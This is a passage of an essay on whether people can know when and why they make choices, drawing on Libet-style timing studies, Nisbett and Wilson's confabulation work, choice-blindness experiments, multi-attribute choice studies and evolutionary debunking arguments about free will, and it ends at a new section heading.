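People can be wrong about when they decided even if deliberation affected their choice. Suppose the customer spends a minute comparing tea with coffee, remembers how badly she slept, and settles on tea. If she becomes aware of this a third of a second late, the comparison still came first. To find out whether it made a difference, we would have to change something she was considering, such as by telling her the coffee is decaffeinated, and see whether she orders differently. We could not find out by timing her awareness.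 More relevant evidence comes from Maoz and colleagues, whose participants mostly chose the charities they had rated more highly.

The experiments do not show that conscious intentions had no effect on the wrist movements, and Ota sets out two reasons why. First, the students had consciously agreed to move their wrists during the experiment, and would not have moved them without that earlier intention. Second, the later urge could have helped to cause the movement even if unconscious activity caused the urge, just as a domino that has been knocked over can knock over the next one. Bonicalzi and Haggard similarly argue that an intention can have an active role in an action without starting it.

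Ota thinks a problem remains even if these replies succeed. People seem to experience their will as the starting point of an action, and that experience is false if unconscious brain activity comes first. This depends on whether the experience really represents anything about what came before the decision. If it does, the customer is wrong about how her decision began, but thinking about her bad night may still have led her to order tea.

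## Do people know what they chose and why?

The customer may not know exactly when she settled on tea, but she will probably feel sure that she chose it, and that she chose it because she slept badly. She could be wrong about either, and psychologists have produced both mistakes in experiments. They have also found that, in some circumstances, people describe their own choices much more accurately than most experts expected.

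### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers tend to put off choosing until they have seen everything. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone said no, and most looked worried that they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad.

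People also credit things that did not influence them. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The two versions moved readers equally, but 86% of those who had read about the crib said it had increased the emotional impact.

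Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their view, people asked for a reason look for a plausible cause, using theories about behaviour that they share with those around them. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

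A person's explanation of a choice may be correct without coming from introspection, since a plausible cause is often the real one. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically realised within 45 seconds that they could turn a cord into a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also gave some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

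### Could an outsider have guessed?

If people work out their reasons from common knowledge, a stranger with the same knowledge should explain their behavior as well as they do. Nisbett and Wilson tested this by describing several experiments to people who had not taken part and asking them to predict the effects. Their predictions closely resembled the participants' reports, including the mistakes. For example, students who had not read about the crib expected it to add to the story's impact, much as those who had read about it said it did. Bibb Latané and John Darley had found the same pattern in experiments on helping. People are less likely to help a stranger in distress when others are present, but participants insisted that the others had not affected them, and people who only heard about the experiments predicted no effect either.

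This evidence concerns the influences that the experimenters chose to study. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports, because most of the things they expected to influence people did not.

Another weakness is that the studies compare groups, while each report is about one person. In one study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. The pairs raised the share of students who gave target answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the pairs and instead gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". But if 10% would have given the target answer anyway, about half of those who gave it were not influenced by the pairs and were right not to mention them, and the experiment cannot show which students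 these were.

The stocking study has a further problem, because position can only have influenced shoppers' choices by affecting something else, such as how soft the stockings felt. Suppose a shopper inspects the stockings from left to right, and the last pair feels softest to her. If she says she chose that pair because it felt softest, she has given her reason correctly, even though she doesn't know why it felt that way. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the study, makes the related objection that researchers have confused the process of deciding, which people may be able to introspect, with the psychological causes of that process.

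This defends the shopper's account of her own thinking, but not her denial that position mattered. That denial was a claim about causes, and for many shoppers it was probably false, though Nisbett and Wilson allow that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accept that their studies don't rule out people reporting their thinking accurately in some conditions, for instance if someone interrupted them while they were thinking or coached them to pay attention.

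### A shovel for the chicken shed

Researchers can more easily show that an explanation is false when the person's speech system has no information about the real cause. This can happen after surgeons disconnect the brain's hemispheres, as with the woman who said she was getting a soda. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed another such patient two pictures at once. Only his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, could see a chicken's claw, and only his right hemisphere could see a snowy scene. He then pointed to a chicken with his right hand, to match the claw, and a shovel with his left, to match the snow. When the researchers asked about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

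The split-brain patient correctly reported which pictures he had chosen but gave the wrong reason for choosing the shovel. Gazzaniga went on to propose that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which builds plausible stories about the person's behaviour (Vogel, 2024, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*). The case shows that somebody can produce such a story without noticing that it leaves out the real cause. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because in most people information about the snow would have reached the hemisphere that speaks.

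### Reasons for choosing the wrong face

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues got people with healthy brains to explain choices they had not made. In their 2005 experiment, which Johansson (2006) summarises in *Choice Blindness*, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had preferred it, but in three of the 15 rounds used a card trick to hand over the other one.

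People noticed at most 26% of these swaps, even counting suspicions they voiced only afterwards. They noticed more when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds. The similarity of the two faces made no significant difference.

People who missed a swap explained why they had preferred the face in their hand. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that the face they had actually chosen lacked, so these could not have been their reason for choosing it. The researchers found no substantial difference in how emotional, specific or certain these explanations were compared with those people gave for their real choices. Johansson thinks this casts doubt on the explanations of real choices too.

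That inference is weak. A man who describes a holiday he never took may sound just like one who took it, so the similarity shows only that nobody can identify a true explanation by its style. The experiment also gives people a false belief about what they chose before asking them why. People who accept that they chose the woman with earrings will naturally look for what they might have liked about her, but people who remember their choice correctly have no false belief to explain. Choice blindness is therefore most directly relevant to people's reports of what they chose, whereas the shoppers in the stocking study knew which pair they had chosen.

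Swaps can also change what people remember choosing. In a computer version with abstract patterns, 20 students detected 19% of the swaps and then took a surprise memory test. They identified their original choice for 86% of the pairs without a swap but 61% of the pairs with one. Guessing would have given 50%.

Some people may have changed their minds instead. Davies, in *Refining our Understanding of Choice Blindness*, discusses a proposal that trying to state reasons distorts a person's preference, so the reasons fit what she now prefers. If so, "I like her earrings" might be true by the time she says it, though "I chose her for her earrings" would still be false. Davies doubts that this explains every case. People's preferences among desserts may change easily, but researchers have also found choice blindness about moral questions. Some participants also gave reasons that fitted the face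 they had really chosen, which suggests they still remembered something about it.

Vogel looked for the source of the false explanations by scanning the brains of 57 people as they silently explained their choices. Explaining a face they had not chosen produced extra activity in regions that people use to understand others. Vogel takes this to support the self-application thesis, but it could also mean that false explanations depend on those regions more than true ones do. The extra activity was all on the right side of the brain, which doesn't fit well with the idea of an interpreter in the left hemisphere.

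### Noticing without saying so

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments at the University of Tübingen that tested whether participants in choice blindness studies notice when they are shown an option they rejected, but say nothing to avoid a fuss. In the first, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs in each of 30 rounds. In eight rounds, the computer then showed them the photograph they had rejected, and they had to explain why they had chosen it. They objected to 56% of these swaps. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick, gave them a sheet showing all the pairs and asked them to mark the swapped ones. They marked 83% of the swapped pairs they had not objected to, but only about 3% of the pairs that had not been swapped.

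Ten people had not objected to any swaps but later identified as many swaps as everyone else. Nine of them said they had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures. If they knowingly made up those reasons to be cooperative, they were not confabulating.

A person who marks the right pairs on a sheet may not have noticed the swaps at the time. She might remember choosing a lake and explaining a mountain, and only realise what had happened when the researchers told her. But 30 of the 41 people mentioned the wrong pictures before the researchers revealed anything.

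The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen in surprise. The pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary round, whether or not the person objected. In the second experiment, they widened even after swaps that people neither objected to nor identified later. Either people noticed these swaps and forgot them, or pupils can respond to a mismatch the person is unaware of.

The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as the 2005 study did. The 23 participants objected to 60% of the swaps but later identified only 29% of those they had let pass. People are bad at remembering strangers' faces, so the participants may have noticed more swaps at the time than they could identify later. They may still have missed many of them.

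Vogel has better evidence of genuine failures to notice swaps, from an online experiment with 200 people. Half of them did not know there would be any swaps, and they failed to report 58%. The other half were told to look for swaps and still missed 24%. People who are looking for swaps should miss fewer than people who are not, so at least 24 of the first group's 58 percentage points, or about two fifths of its unreported swaps, were probably genuine misses. The rest could include swaps that people noticed but did not report, and swaps they would have noticed if they had been looking.

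People may also know more about their choices than their first answers suggest. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with guided interviews, in which an interviewer helped people recall how they had made a choice instead of asking them to justify it. People detected 80% of the swaps with the interview and 33% without it. The interview may have worked by strengthening their memory of the face they chose, so this is better evidence that people can know what they chose than that they can know why.

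### Trusting the photograph

Someone who is handed a photograph has good reason to believe it is the one she chose, because experimenters rarely hand over the wrong one. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a photograph seems wrong to her 90% of the time when it is the wrong one and 10% of the time when it is the right one. If she thinks mix-ups happen once in a thousand rounds, the chance that a photograph that seems wrong really is wrong is

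(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ [(0.001 × 0.9) + (0.999 × 0.1)] ≈ 1%.

She should then conclude that she has probably misremembered. But if she thinks the experimenter mixes up one photograph in five, the same calculation gives 69%, and she should object.

In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested whether doubts about the experimenter affect how often people report that their choice was swapped. In the first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer, which then showed them the wrong face in three of 15 rounds. After seeing each face, the students clicked a button to give their reason for choosing it, and one button said they had chosen the other card. For two groups, the computer appeared to crash after the first swap. An actor posing as an experimenter fixed it confidently for one group, and for the other he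 admitted that he lacked the skills.

At the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent experimenter said they had chosen the other card, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of a third group, whose computer had not crashed. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed significantly.

In two further experiments, Marchant and colleagues raised doubts before the task, first through a conversation with an actor in the waiting room and then through a welcome message to 442 people online. Both times, people with doubts reported the first swap more often, but the effect faded. They were also slightly more likely to reject faces they really had chosen. In the online experiment, they did this in 3.9% of ordinary rounds, compared with 2.4% for people who had read a reassuring message. So the doubts probably made people more willing to object, but may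 not have made them better at noticing swaps. Still, they objected far more often to swapped faces than to their real choices, so they must have had some memory of what they had chosen.

People can also trust a misleading cue so much that they reject what they wanted. Vogel describes an experiment in which 80 people dragged a cursor to the face they preferred. In some rounds, the computer forced the cursor towards the other face but then showed them the one they had wanted. In 59% of these rounds, they said with great confidence that the face they were shown was not their choice. Their inference was false but reasonable, since a cursor that goes to the wrong place usually does produce the wrong result.

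### A hundred choices between homes

None of these experiments could directly check whether the reason a person gave was the real one. That requires knowing what influenced that particular person, and one choice shows very little of this. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, therefore asked each person to make a hundred choices.

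In three of their five studies, about 240 people each chose between pairs of imaginary homes to rent or pairs of real films. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it afterwards.

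The full version of the model assumes that people give each attribute a weight, which reflects how much they care about it, and add up the results:

value = (*w*₁ × *a*₁) + (*w*₂ × *a*₂) + … + (*w*₉ × *a*₉).

Each *a* is the option's score on an attribute and each *w* is that attribute's weight. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else zero. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.715 to her. One that scores 0.3 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen is worth 0.425, so she chooses the first home.

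The researchers ran this calculation in reverse. Someone who keeps choosing larger homes with worse kitchens must care more about size than about kitchens, and a hundred choices are enough for a computer to estimate all nine weights.

Many people simplify the calculation. They may base their decision on a single attribute, treat all the attributes they care about as equally important, or note which home is better on each attribute without considering by how much. Combining these shortcuts gives six methods, including the full calculation, which only 40% of people used. Research in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everybody used the full calculation, and so probably underestimated how well people who took shortcuts understood their own choices. An older study that Vogel mentions found a correlation of only 0.34 between what 13 stockbrokers said mattered to them and the weights that researchers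 inferred from their judgements.

After the hundred choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said which shortcuts they had used. Morris and colleagues compared these answers with the model's results. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean a person's reported weights followed exactly the same pattern as her inferred ones.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
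|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and inferred weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for observers' reports | 0.63 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| People who identified their exact method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people in the home studies used a single attribute, and they could score perfectly just by naming it. But excluding these people lowers the correlations only slightly. The results would have surprised most specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

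People knew less about their method than about their weights, but their accuracy was still two or three times the 17% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. People who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others.

### A better observer test

Morris and colleagues also improved on the old comparison with observers. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and tried to report that person's weights and method. The observers were less accurate than the participants, even though only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy. The participants' own reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and about five times as much for films.

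The observers' correlation of 0.63 for homes shows that a person could learn a good deal about her reasons just by looking back over her choices. Her additional accuracy might come from introspection or from other knowledge about herself. A woman who has always hated small rooms could guess that size mattered to her without remembering how she made these choices.

Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they judged. But they accept that these findings don't rule it out. They suggest influencing people's choices in a way nobody would predict, such as with a subtle visual cue, and seeing whether their reports change to match.

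Even if the participants used introspection, they may not have observed their weights directly. Someone who remembers thinking "too much traffic" has evidence that no observer has, and she can infer from it that traffic mattered to her. Peter Carruthers, who thinks people interpret their own silent words and images, could explain the results this way.

The design also works on AI systems. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to make choices about things such as flats, loans and holidays using randomly generated weights. The models could then report these weights with some accuracy. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from general knowledge about what people want from a flat. Further training in explaining their choices made their reports more accurate, even about other kinds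 of choice.

### What the table left out

The home studies conflict with the stocking study less than they seem to. Participants only had to report on attributes they had seen in a table, all of which were sensible reasons for choosing a home. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate in such cases, when the real influences are noticeable and plausible. The position of a pair of stockings is not a plausible reason for thinking it better made. Morris and colleagues varied the order of the two homes but did not ask people whether it had affected them. A participant could have leaned slightly towards the home on the right, like the shoppers, and still have accurately reported how much weight she gave each attribute.

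In these studies, people's reports were clearly more accurate than observers'. This is harder for Nisbett and Wilson to explain, because they predicted that such reports would generally be no more accurate than an outsider's. But choices outside the laboratory rarely come with a table of attributes, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of what influences them when those influences aren't listed.

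### Tea, sleep and the queue

The customer's report that she ordered tea is unlikely to be wrong. People report swaps more often when they are confident about their choice, and some evidence suggests that they also do so when the choice matters to them or they know the options well. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps. In another study, people noticed almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. People can still miss swaps of familiar products, though. Vogel lists a study that found choice blindness among shoppers who had just sampled jam and tea.

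Her statement that she chose tea because she slept badly is less certain, but she has good grounds for it if she was thinking about sleep while she compared the drinks. She would have much weaker grounds for denying that the queue or the order of the menu affected her. If she never noticed such an influence, or would not expect it to matter, she can rely on little except her theory of what affects people. She could also be right about sleep but leave out another cause. Her bad night might have ruled out coffee, while what the person ahead of her ordered led her to choose tea over hot chocolate.

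## Does an evolved origin make reports of choice unreliable?

Experimenters catch people in particular mistakes, such as explaining a choice they never made. An argument from evolution would cast doubt on every report of choice at once:

1. Natural selection gave people a sense of agency because it was useful to their ancestors.
2. It would have been just as useful if it had been inaccurate.
3. So the fact that people have it is no evidence that it is accurate.

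Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it challenges a belief by its origin rather than by weighing the reasons for and against it. The café customer's only reason for believing that she chose tea may be that it seems that way to her. If the argument works, that seeming doesn't support her belief.

### Beliefs with bad origins

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) sets out the general form of debunking arguments. The process that explains why a person holds a belief is "off track", meaning that it does not respond to the truth, so the belief is unjustified. The simplest case is somebody who decides what to believe by tossing a coin.

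Every belief has causes, so identifying one is not enough to debunk the belief. Kahane mentions a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease drew Marx to the subject, he might then have found good reasons for what he wrote. To debunk a belief, one has to show that its cause does not track the truth and also excluded any influence that does.

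A successful debunking argument removes a person's justification for a belief without showing that the belief is false, since even a belief picked by coin toss can be true. It does the most damage to beliefs that have no other support. The customer's friend heard her order, so there would still be good evidence for "I ordered tea" even if her own sense of having done it were worthless. Nobody can check in the same way whether she could have ordered coffee given exactly the same past.

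The first premise is conjecture, and the sense of agency may have been a by-product of something else. Kahane points out that being a by-product would not help to defend a belief, because an accidental origin usually has even less to do with the truth. A by-product of something accurate is an exception. For example, if the feeling of agency came from the system that predicts one's own movements, it would inherit some of that system's accuracy.

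The second premise needs more care, and a debate about values shows how to test it. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against philosophers who think some things are good or bad whatever anybody's attitudes are. She says that if selection shaped people's values without regard to such truths, those values would be right only by chance. Her opponents could reply that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive what was really good, but Street has a simpler explanation. Parents who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants. Like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface, the judgement connected a situation with a useful response, and it would have worked equally well if it were false.

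Street's argument applies only to some beliefs. An animal that cannot tell when there is a fire in front of it may burn to death, so accurate beliefs about fire help it survive. Most animals would gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, and the organs needed to do so would use energy. The test for any report of choice is therefore whether a false version would have helped our ancestors as much as a true one.

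### Who stepped on the twig?

Suppose a woman walking through a forest hears a twig snap. If she stepped on it, she can ignore the sound, but if she didn't, there may be a leopard behind her. She would eventually be eaten if she always assumed that she had made such sounds, and she would waste her day fleeing harmless noises if she never did. Similarly, if she shakes a tree and mistakenly thinks that she, rather than the wind, made its fruit fall, she will waste her strength shaking other trees. She benefits in both cases from being right about what she caused, so the second premise looks false for "I did it" and "I controlled the result".

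Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, call this kind of link between truth and success a "Milvian bridge", after the battle in 312 that the emperor Constantine won, supposedly because his Christian beliefs were true. They think such a link exists for everyday beliefs about the physical world, but not for religious ones.

Wilkins and Griffiths answer the common objection that selection favours fitness and not truth by arguing that being right is one way an animal becomes fit. Some frogs signal to each other by waving a leg. Biologists can sensibly ask whether this evolved because it is silent or because other frogs can see it beside a noisy stream, and the evidence favours the second explanation. It would make no sense to ask whether it evolved for noisy streams or for fitness, because signalling beside noisy streams is how waving makes the frogs fitter.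 Wilkins and Griffiths add that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen, which would be a lot of oxygen to use on forming beliefs that were usually wrong.

Accuracy also takes resources, so on their view organisms get as much relevant truth as their resources allow. As with the rustle in the grass, a woman who is unsure whether she stepped on the twig is safer assuming that something else did. If she is unsure whether her shaking brought down the fruit, a few more shakes take little effort, so she may do best to assume that shaking works. Selection could therefore have led people to claim too little agency in one situation and too much in another, but an explanation that can account for errors in both directions does not predict much.

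Wilkins and Griffiths cite a review by Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett, who looked for false beliefs that selection had favoured. McKay and Dennett thought the most plausible case was people's unrealistically positive view of themselves and their prospects. An inflated sense of control might be an example, although people who have a lot of control sometimes underestimate it.

Usefulness is weaker evidence of accuracy when people report their reasons. A customer who knows that she avoids coffee because it affects her sleep can go back to it when she finds a good decaf, so being right has some benefit. But people also benefit from giving reasons that others like. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, imagines somebody explaining that he ate the last cookie so that nobody else would feel awkward about it. This explanation could help him even if it were false, and he might be more convincing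 if he believed it.

### Could a false belief in freedom have paid?

The second premise is most plausible for the belief that one's choices are undetermined, meaning that exactly the same past could have led to a different choice. A false belief about fire or leopards can get an animal hurt, but an animal that plans by comparing its options will do equally well whether or not its choices are determined. It is an open question whether a false belief that they are undetermined would have brought any benefit.

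Ekstrand (2024), in *An Interdisciplinary Analysis of Decision Variability and the Illusion of Free Will*, has the most detailed account of what the benefit might be. He starts from the value of being unpredictable, which he illustrates with a game. Two players each hold up one or two fingers at the same moment. If the total is odd, player 1 wins that number of dollars, and if it is even, player 2 does. Let *p* be the probability that player 1 shows one finger. Her average winnings are

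3 − 5*p* if player 2 shows one finger, and 7*p* − 4 if player 2 shows two.

These are equal when *p* is 7/12, and she then wins about eight cents a round on average, whatever her opponent does. If she always showed the same number, her opponent would soon notice and beat her. Animals that vary their routes are likewise harder to ambush, and some variation also helps them learn what works. Ekstrand concludes that decisions evolved to be moderately random.

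This would create a problem for a creature that thinks about itself. It would sometimes do something unlikely, know it had done so, and find no reason. It might then waste time wondering why it put on a sweater in a colour it hadn't worn for years, instead of thinking about the remark that upset a close friend. Ekstrand proposes that evolution solved this with an emotion that makes each decision seem to come from the self, so that "because I wanted to" is enough of an explanation. He concludes that belief in free will "would likely arise regardless of its actual existence", which is almost exactly the second premise.

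As evidence, Ekstrand cites Libet's timings and studies in which people invented explanations for behaviour that experimenters had triggered, for instance by stimulating the brain. At most, these show that people can be wrong about how their actions began, not that the feeling of authorship saves time or that creatures without it would brood over minor choices such as a sweater. The feeling is also badly suited to saving time, because it accompanies making a hurtful remark just as much as choosing a sweater. A creature that needed to save time could think longest about the decisions with the worst consequences.

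Ekstrand thinks some of the variation in decisions is genuinely random. If so, the same past could have led a person to choose a different sweater, and she would be right to believe this. But she would be wrong to think she had any control over how the randomness turned out.

In another story, based on motivation, two early minds compete. One knows that the universe is deterministic and that it cannot change any outcome. The other wrongly believes that its choices are not determined, so it pursues its goals harder, and modern people descend from it.

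The supposedly accurate mind has a false belief, because determinism does not imply that actions make no difference. If a fish escapes a pike by darting into the weeds, it survives because it darted, even if earlier causes made it dart. A fish that thought darting was pointless would be mistaken and would not escape. The story therefore shows that it is useful to hold the true belief that one's actions matter. It also omits the most likely competitor, a creature that, presumably like real fish, has no opinion about determinism.

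Psychologists have tested whether weakening people's belief in free will changes their behavior. In an experiment by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler, people cheated more after reading arguments against free will, but others who repeated the experiment found no such effect. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The experiments did weaken people's belief in free will, but Genschow and colleagues found little evidence that this changed anything else once they allowed for small samples and selective publication. This is only weak evidence against the motivation story, because a person who reads a discouraging passage for five minutes still has a lifetime's habit of making choices, so her behavior is a poor guide to that of someone who never had the belief.

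The benefit might also be social. Science Trends' *An Evolutionary Perspective On Free Will Belief* notes that people in every culture punish those who harm them or their group, even at great personal sacrifice, and that this probably deters wrongdoing. Believing that wrongdoers acted freely could make people readier to punish them. But punishment deters only people whose choices respond to what they expect to happen. This kind of freedom is compatible with determinism, so again the useful part of the belief may be true.

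Evolutionary reasoning can even support the opposite conclusion. *A naturalistic argument against libertarian free will scepticism* (2026) defends libertarian free will, the kind that could not exist if determinism were true. It argues that the ability to settle matters that earlier events had left open would have been an evolutionary advantage. If evolution can explain both a false belief in undetermined choice and a true one, we cannot tell from the belief's origin whether it is true.

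### Debunking without evolution

Philosophers who argue directly against the belief in undetermined choice mostly leave evolution out. In his book *Bound*, Shaun Nichols argues that people look inward, find nothing that forces their choice, and conclude that nothing does. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks this is a mistake because introspection misses many of the causes of a choice.

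Kissel (2022), in *Thinking Reasonably about Indeterministic Choice Beliefs*, raises the same kind of objection to Nichols that Nichols raised to Horgan with the headache example. If a ball lands in a potted plant and the lights go out, people who see no cause for the lights going out don't conclude that nothing caused it. Defenders of Nichols's approach can say that people overrate their understanding of their own minds, as they do with locks and bicycles. But people think locks and bicycles are deterministic, so this hardly explains why they think their choices are not.

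Kissel suggests a different mistake. Suppose someone who has resolved to eat wholesome food is choosing between three wholesome dishes, one high in protein, one in vitamins and one in energy. Her reasons favour all three dishes but don't require her to pick any particular one. When she picks one, she notices that her reasons left the matter open and infers that the causes of her choice did too. This explanation avoids the problem with the lights, because lights do not go out for reasons. Kissel offers it as a proposal and has no experiment to support it, but it predicts that people should feel less sure that their choice was undetermined when one option was obviously best.

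*Why people believe in indeterminist free will* traces the belief to prospection, the imagining of future possibilities to guide action. On this account, the imagining is useful and the belief is a by-product of it, whether or not the belief is useful too. This explanation seems more likely than one in which evolution selected a false belief for its own sake, since it requires only the kind of planning that people are known to do.

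If any of these explanations is right, the impression that a choice was undetermined is poor evidence that it was. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people might still make undetermined choices. None of the explanations casts doubt on the customer's belief that she picked tea.

### Why laboratory errors do not settle everyday accuracy

The evolutionary argument is weakest for reports such as "I did it", but experimenters have led people to claim some responsibility for things that others did, such as stopping a cursor on a toy swan. How often such reports are false in daily life also depends on how often people are in situations where they could make that mistake.

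Suppose, to invent some figures, that a woman says "I did it" about 98% of the events she caused and 60% of the events she did not cause. This would be a dreadful rate of false claims. If she caused 99% of the events in question, Bayes' rule gives the chance that her report is right:

(0.99 × 0.98) ÷ [(0.99 × 0.98) + (0.01 × 0.60)] ≈ 99.4%.

If she caused only half of them, it is

(0.5 × 0.98) ÷ [(0.5 × 0.98) + (0.5 × 0.60)] ≈ 62%.

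The same figures show how far to trust her when she says she didn't do it:

| Share of events she caused | Chance that "I did it" is right | Chance that "I didn't do it" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.4% | 17% |
| 50% | 62% | 95% |

Her ability to tell whether she caused an event is the same in both rows. She will often be wrong in an experiment where someone else secretly controls half the events, but her claims will nearly always be right at home, where nobody else moves her hands.

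But her report accounts for less than half a percentage point of the 99.4%, because the chance that she caused the event was already 99% before she said anything. A stranger who answered "she did it" every time without looking would be right 99% of the time. She is right only 97.4% of the time, because she disowns some of her own actions. So a person can be right nearly all the time with almost no ability to tell her own actions from other people's.

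To credit people with the ability, we would need to know how often they falsely claim to have caused an event in ordinary conditions. The 60% is meant to represent a situation in which somebody has made the cues misleading. If the woman can feel her own arm and nobody is trying to fool her, the rate might be closer to 5%. Her claim would then raise the chance that she caused an event from 50% to about 95%.

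The figures also show that selection could have favoured an accurate sense of agency where a creature's own effects are mixed up with those of others, as when a twig snaps or fruit falls. The creature would gain little by checking whether it moved its own limbs, because "it was me" is such a safe guess.

Reports of reasons also need to be compared with an outsider's, because a plausible reason may be right simply because it is common. Morris and colleagues made that comparison and found that people's own reports were more accurate.

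### Reasons made up afterwards

Cushman argues that people can benefit from explaining their actions wrongly. He uses "rationalisation" to mean acting first, then inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and often adopting them. In one experiment he cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had chosen Greece began to like it more. This looks like a plain error, since people are supposed to choose Greece because they like it.

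Cushman argues that much behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social custom, which contain useful information that reasoning cannot reach directly. His example is an infant who crawls to a high place and pulls back from the edge. She acts on instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous or wanting to avoid falling. If she then interprets herself as someone who thinks heights are dangerous, and adopts that belief, she has learned something true that she can use when she plans. This resembles inverse planning, in which people infer a stranger's goal from his path, except that the infant's goal did not exist until she inferred it.

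Rationalising fails when the action was a mistake. Cushman imagines someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room. If she rationalised this, she would conclude that the cookies were in the living room or that she hadn't wanted any. Cushman accepts such failures but says that rationalising is beneficial on average.

Some critics object that Cushman infers the average benefit of rationalisation from the assumption that it must have evolved because it was beneficial, when it may have been beneficial only in a few kinds of situation. Others agree that it is beneficial but doubt that learning is the main benefit. They suggest that people who act on the reasons they give are easier to predict, and so make better partners in societies that depend on cooperation. Cushman's example of the infant also does not show how often adults learn anything true in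 this way, because adults usually act from several influences at once and already have beliefs of their own.

Even if Cushman is right about the benefits of rationalisation, those benefits do not make the report true. He calls rationalisation a "useful fiction" that constructs beliefs and desires "where none had existed". If the infant could talk and said "I pulled back because I thought I would fall", she would be wrong about why she pulled back. This is the best case for the second premise of the evolutionary argument, since her false report is useful. But it is useful only because it leads to a true belief about heights.

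The customer's case could be less clear. Suppose she ordered tea out of habit, without thinking about sleep, and afterwards says she wanted to sleep well. That wasn't her reason today, because she wasn't acting on it. But she may have formed the habit because she slept better on days when she drank tea. Sleep would then help explain her order, but she would be mistaken in reporting it as today's reason rather than as the origin of her habit. If she was copying the person ahead of her in the queue, sleep would not help explain her order.

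### Standing by a reason

Perhaps the customer's statement is a commitment as well as a description. When she tells her friend that she chose tea in order to sleep, she gives the friend something to hold her to. If the waiter mentions that this tea contains as much caffeine as coffee, she ought to want to change her order. If she shrugs and drinks it, her friend can fairly ask whether she meant what she said. On this view, stating a reason is partly like making a promise, and a person has an authority over it that no observer has, because only she can commit herself to avoiding caffeine, even if her friend can predict that she will avoid it.

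This explains why people speak so confidently about their reasons, and why "the evidence suggests that I wanted to sleep" would sound odd. But they can still be wrong. The customer's statement commits her to treating sleep as a reason from now on. As with other parts of her self-model, though, acting on it cannot change why she ordered tea.

A commitment can help make later reports true. Suppose the customer told her friend last week that she was giving up afternoon coffee to help her sleep. Today she hesitates at the counter, remembers saying so, and orders tea. When she says she chose tea to help her sleep, she is right, partly because of what she told her friend. If people generally try to act on the reasons they have given, their explanations will become more accurate over time, even if they get no better at introspection.

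## If the feeling misleads, are decisions still real?

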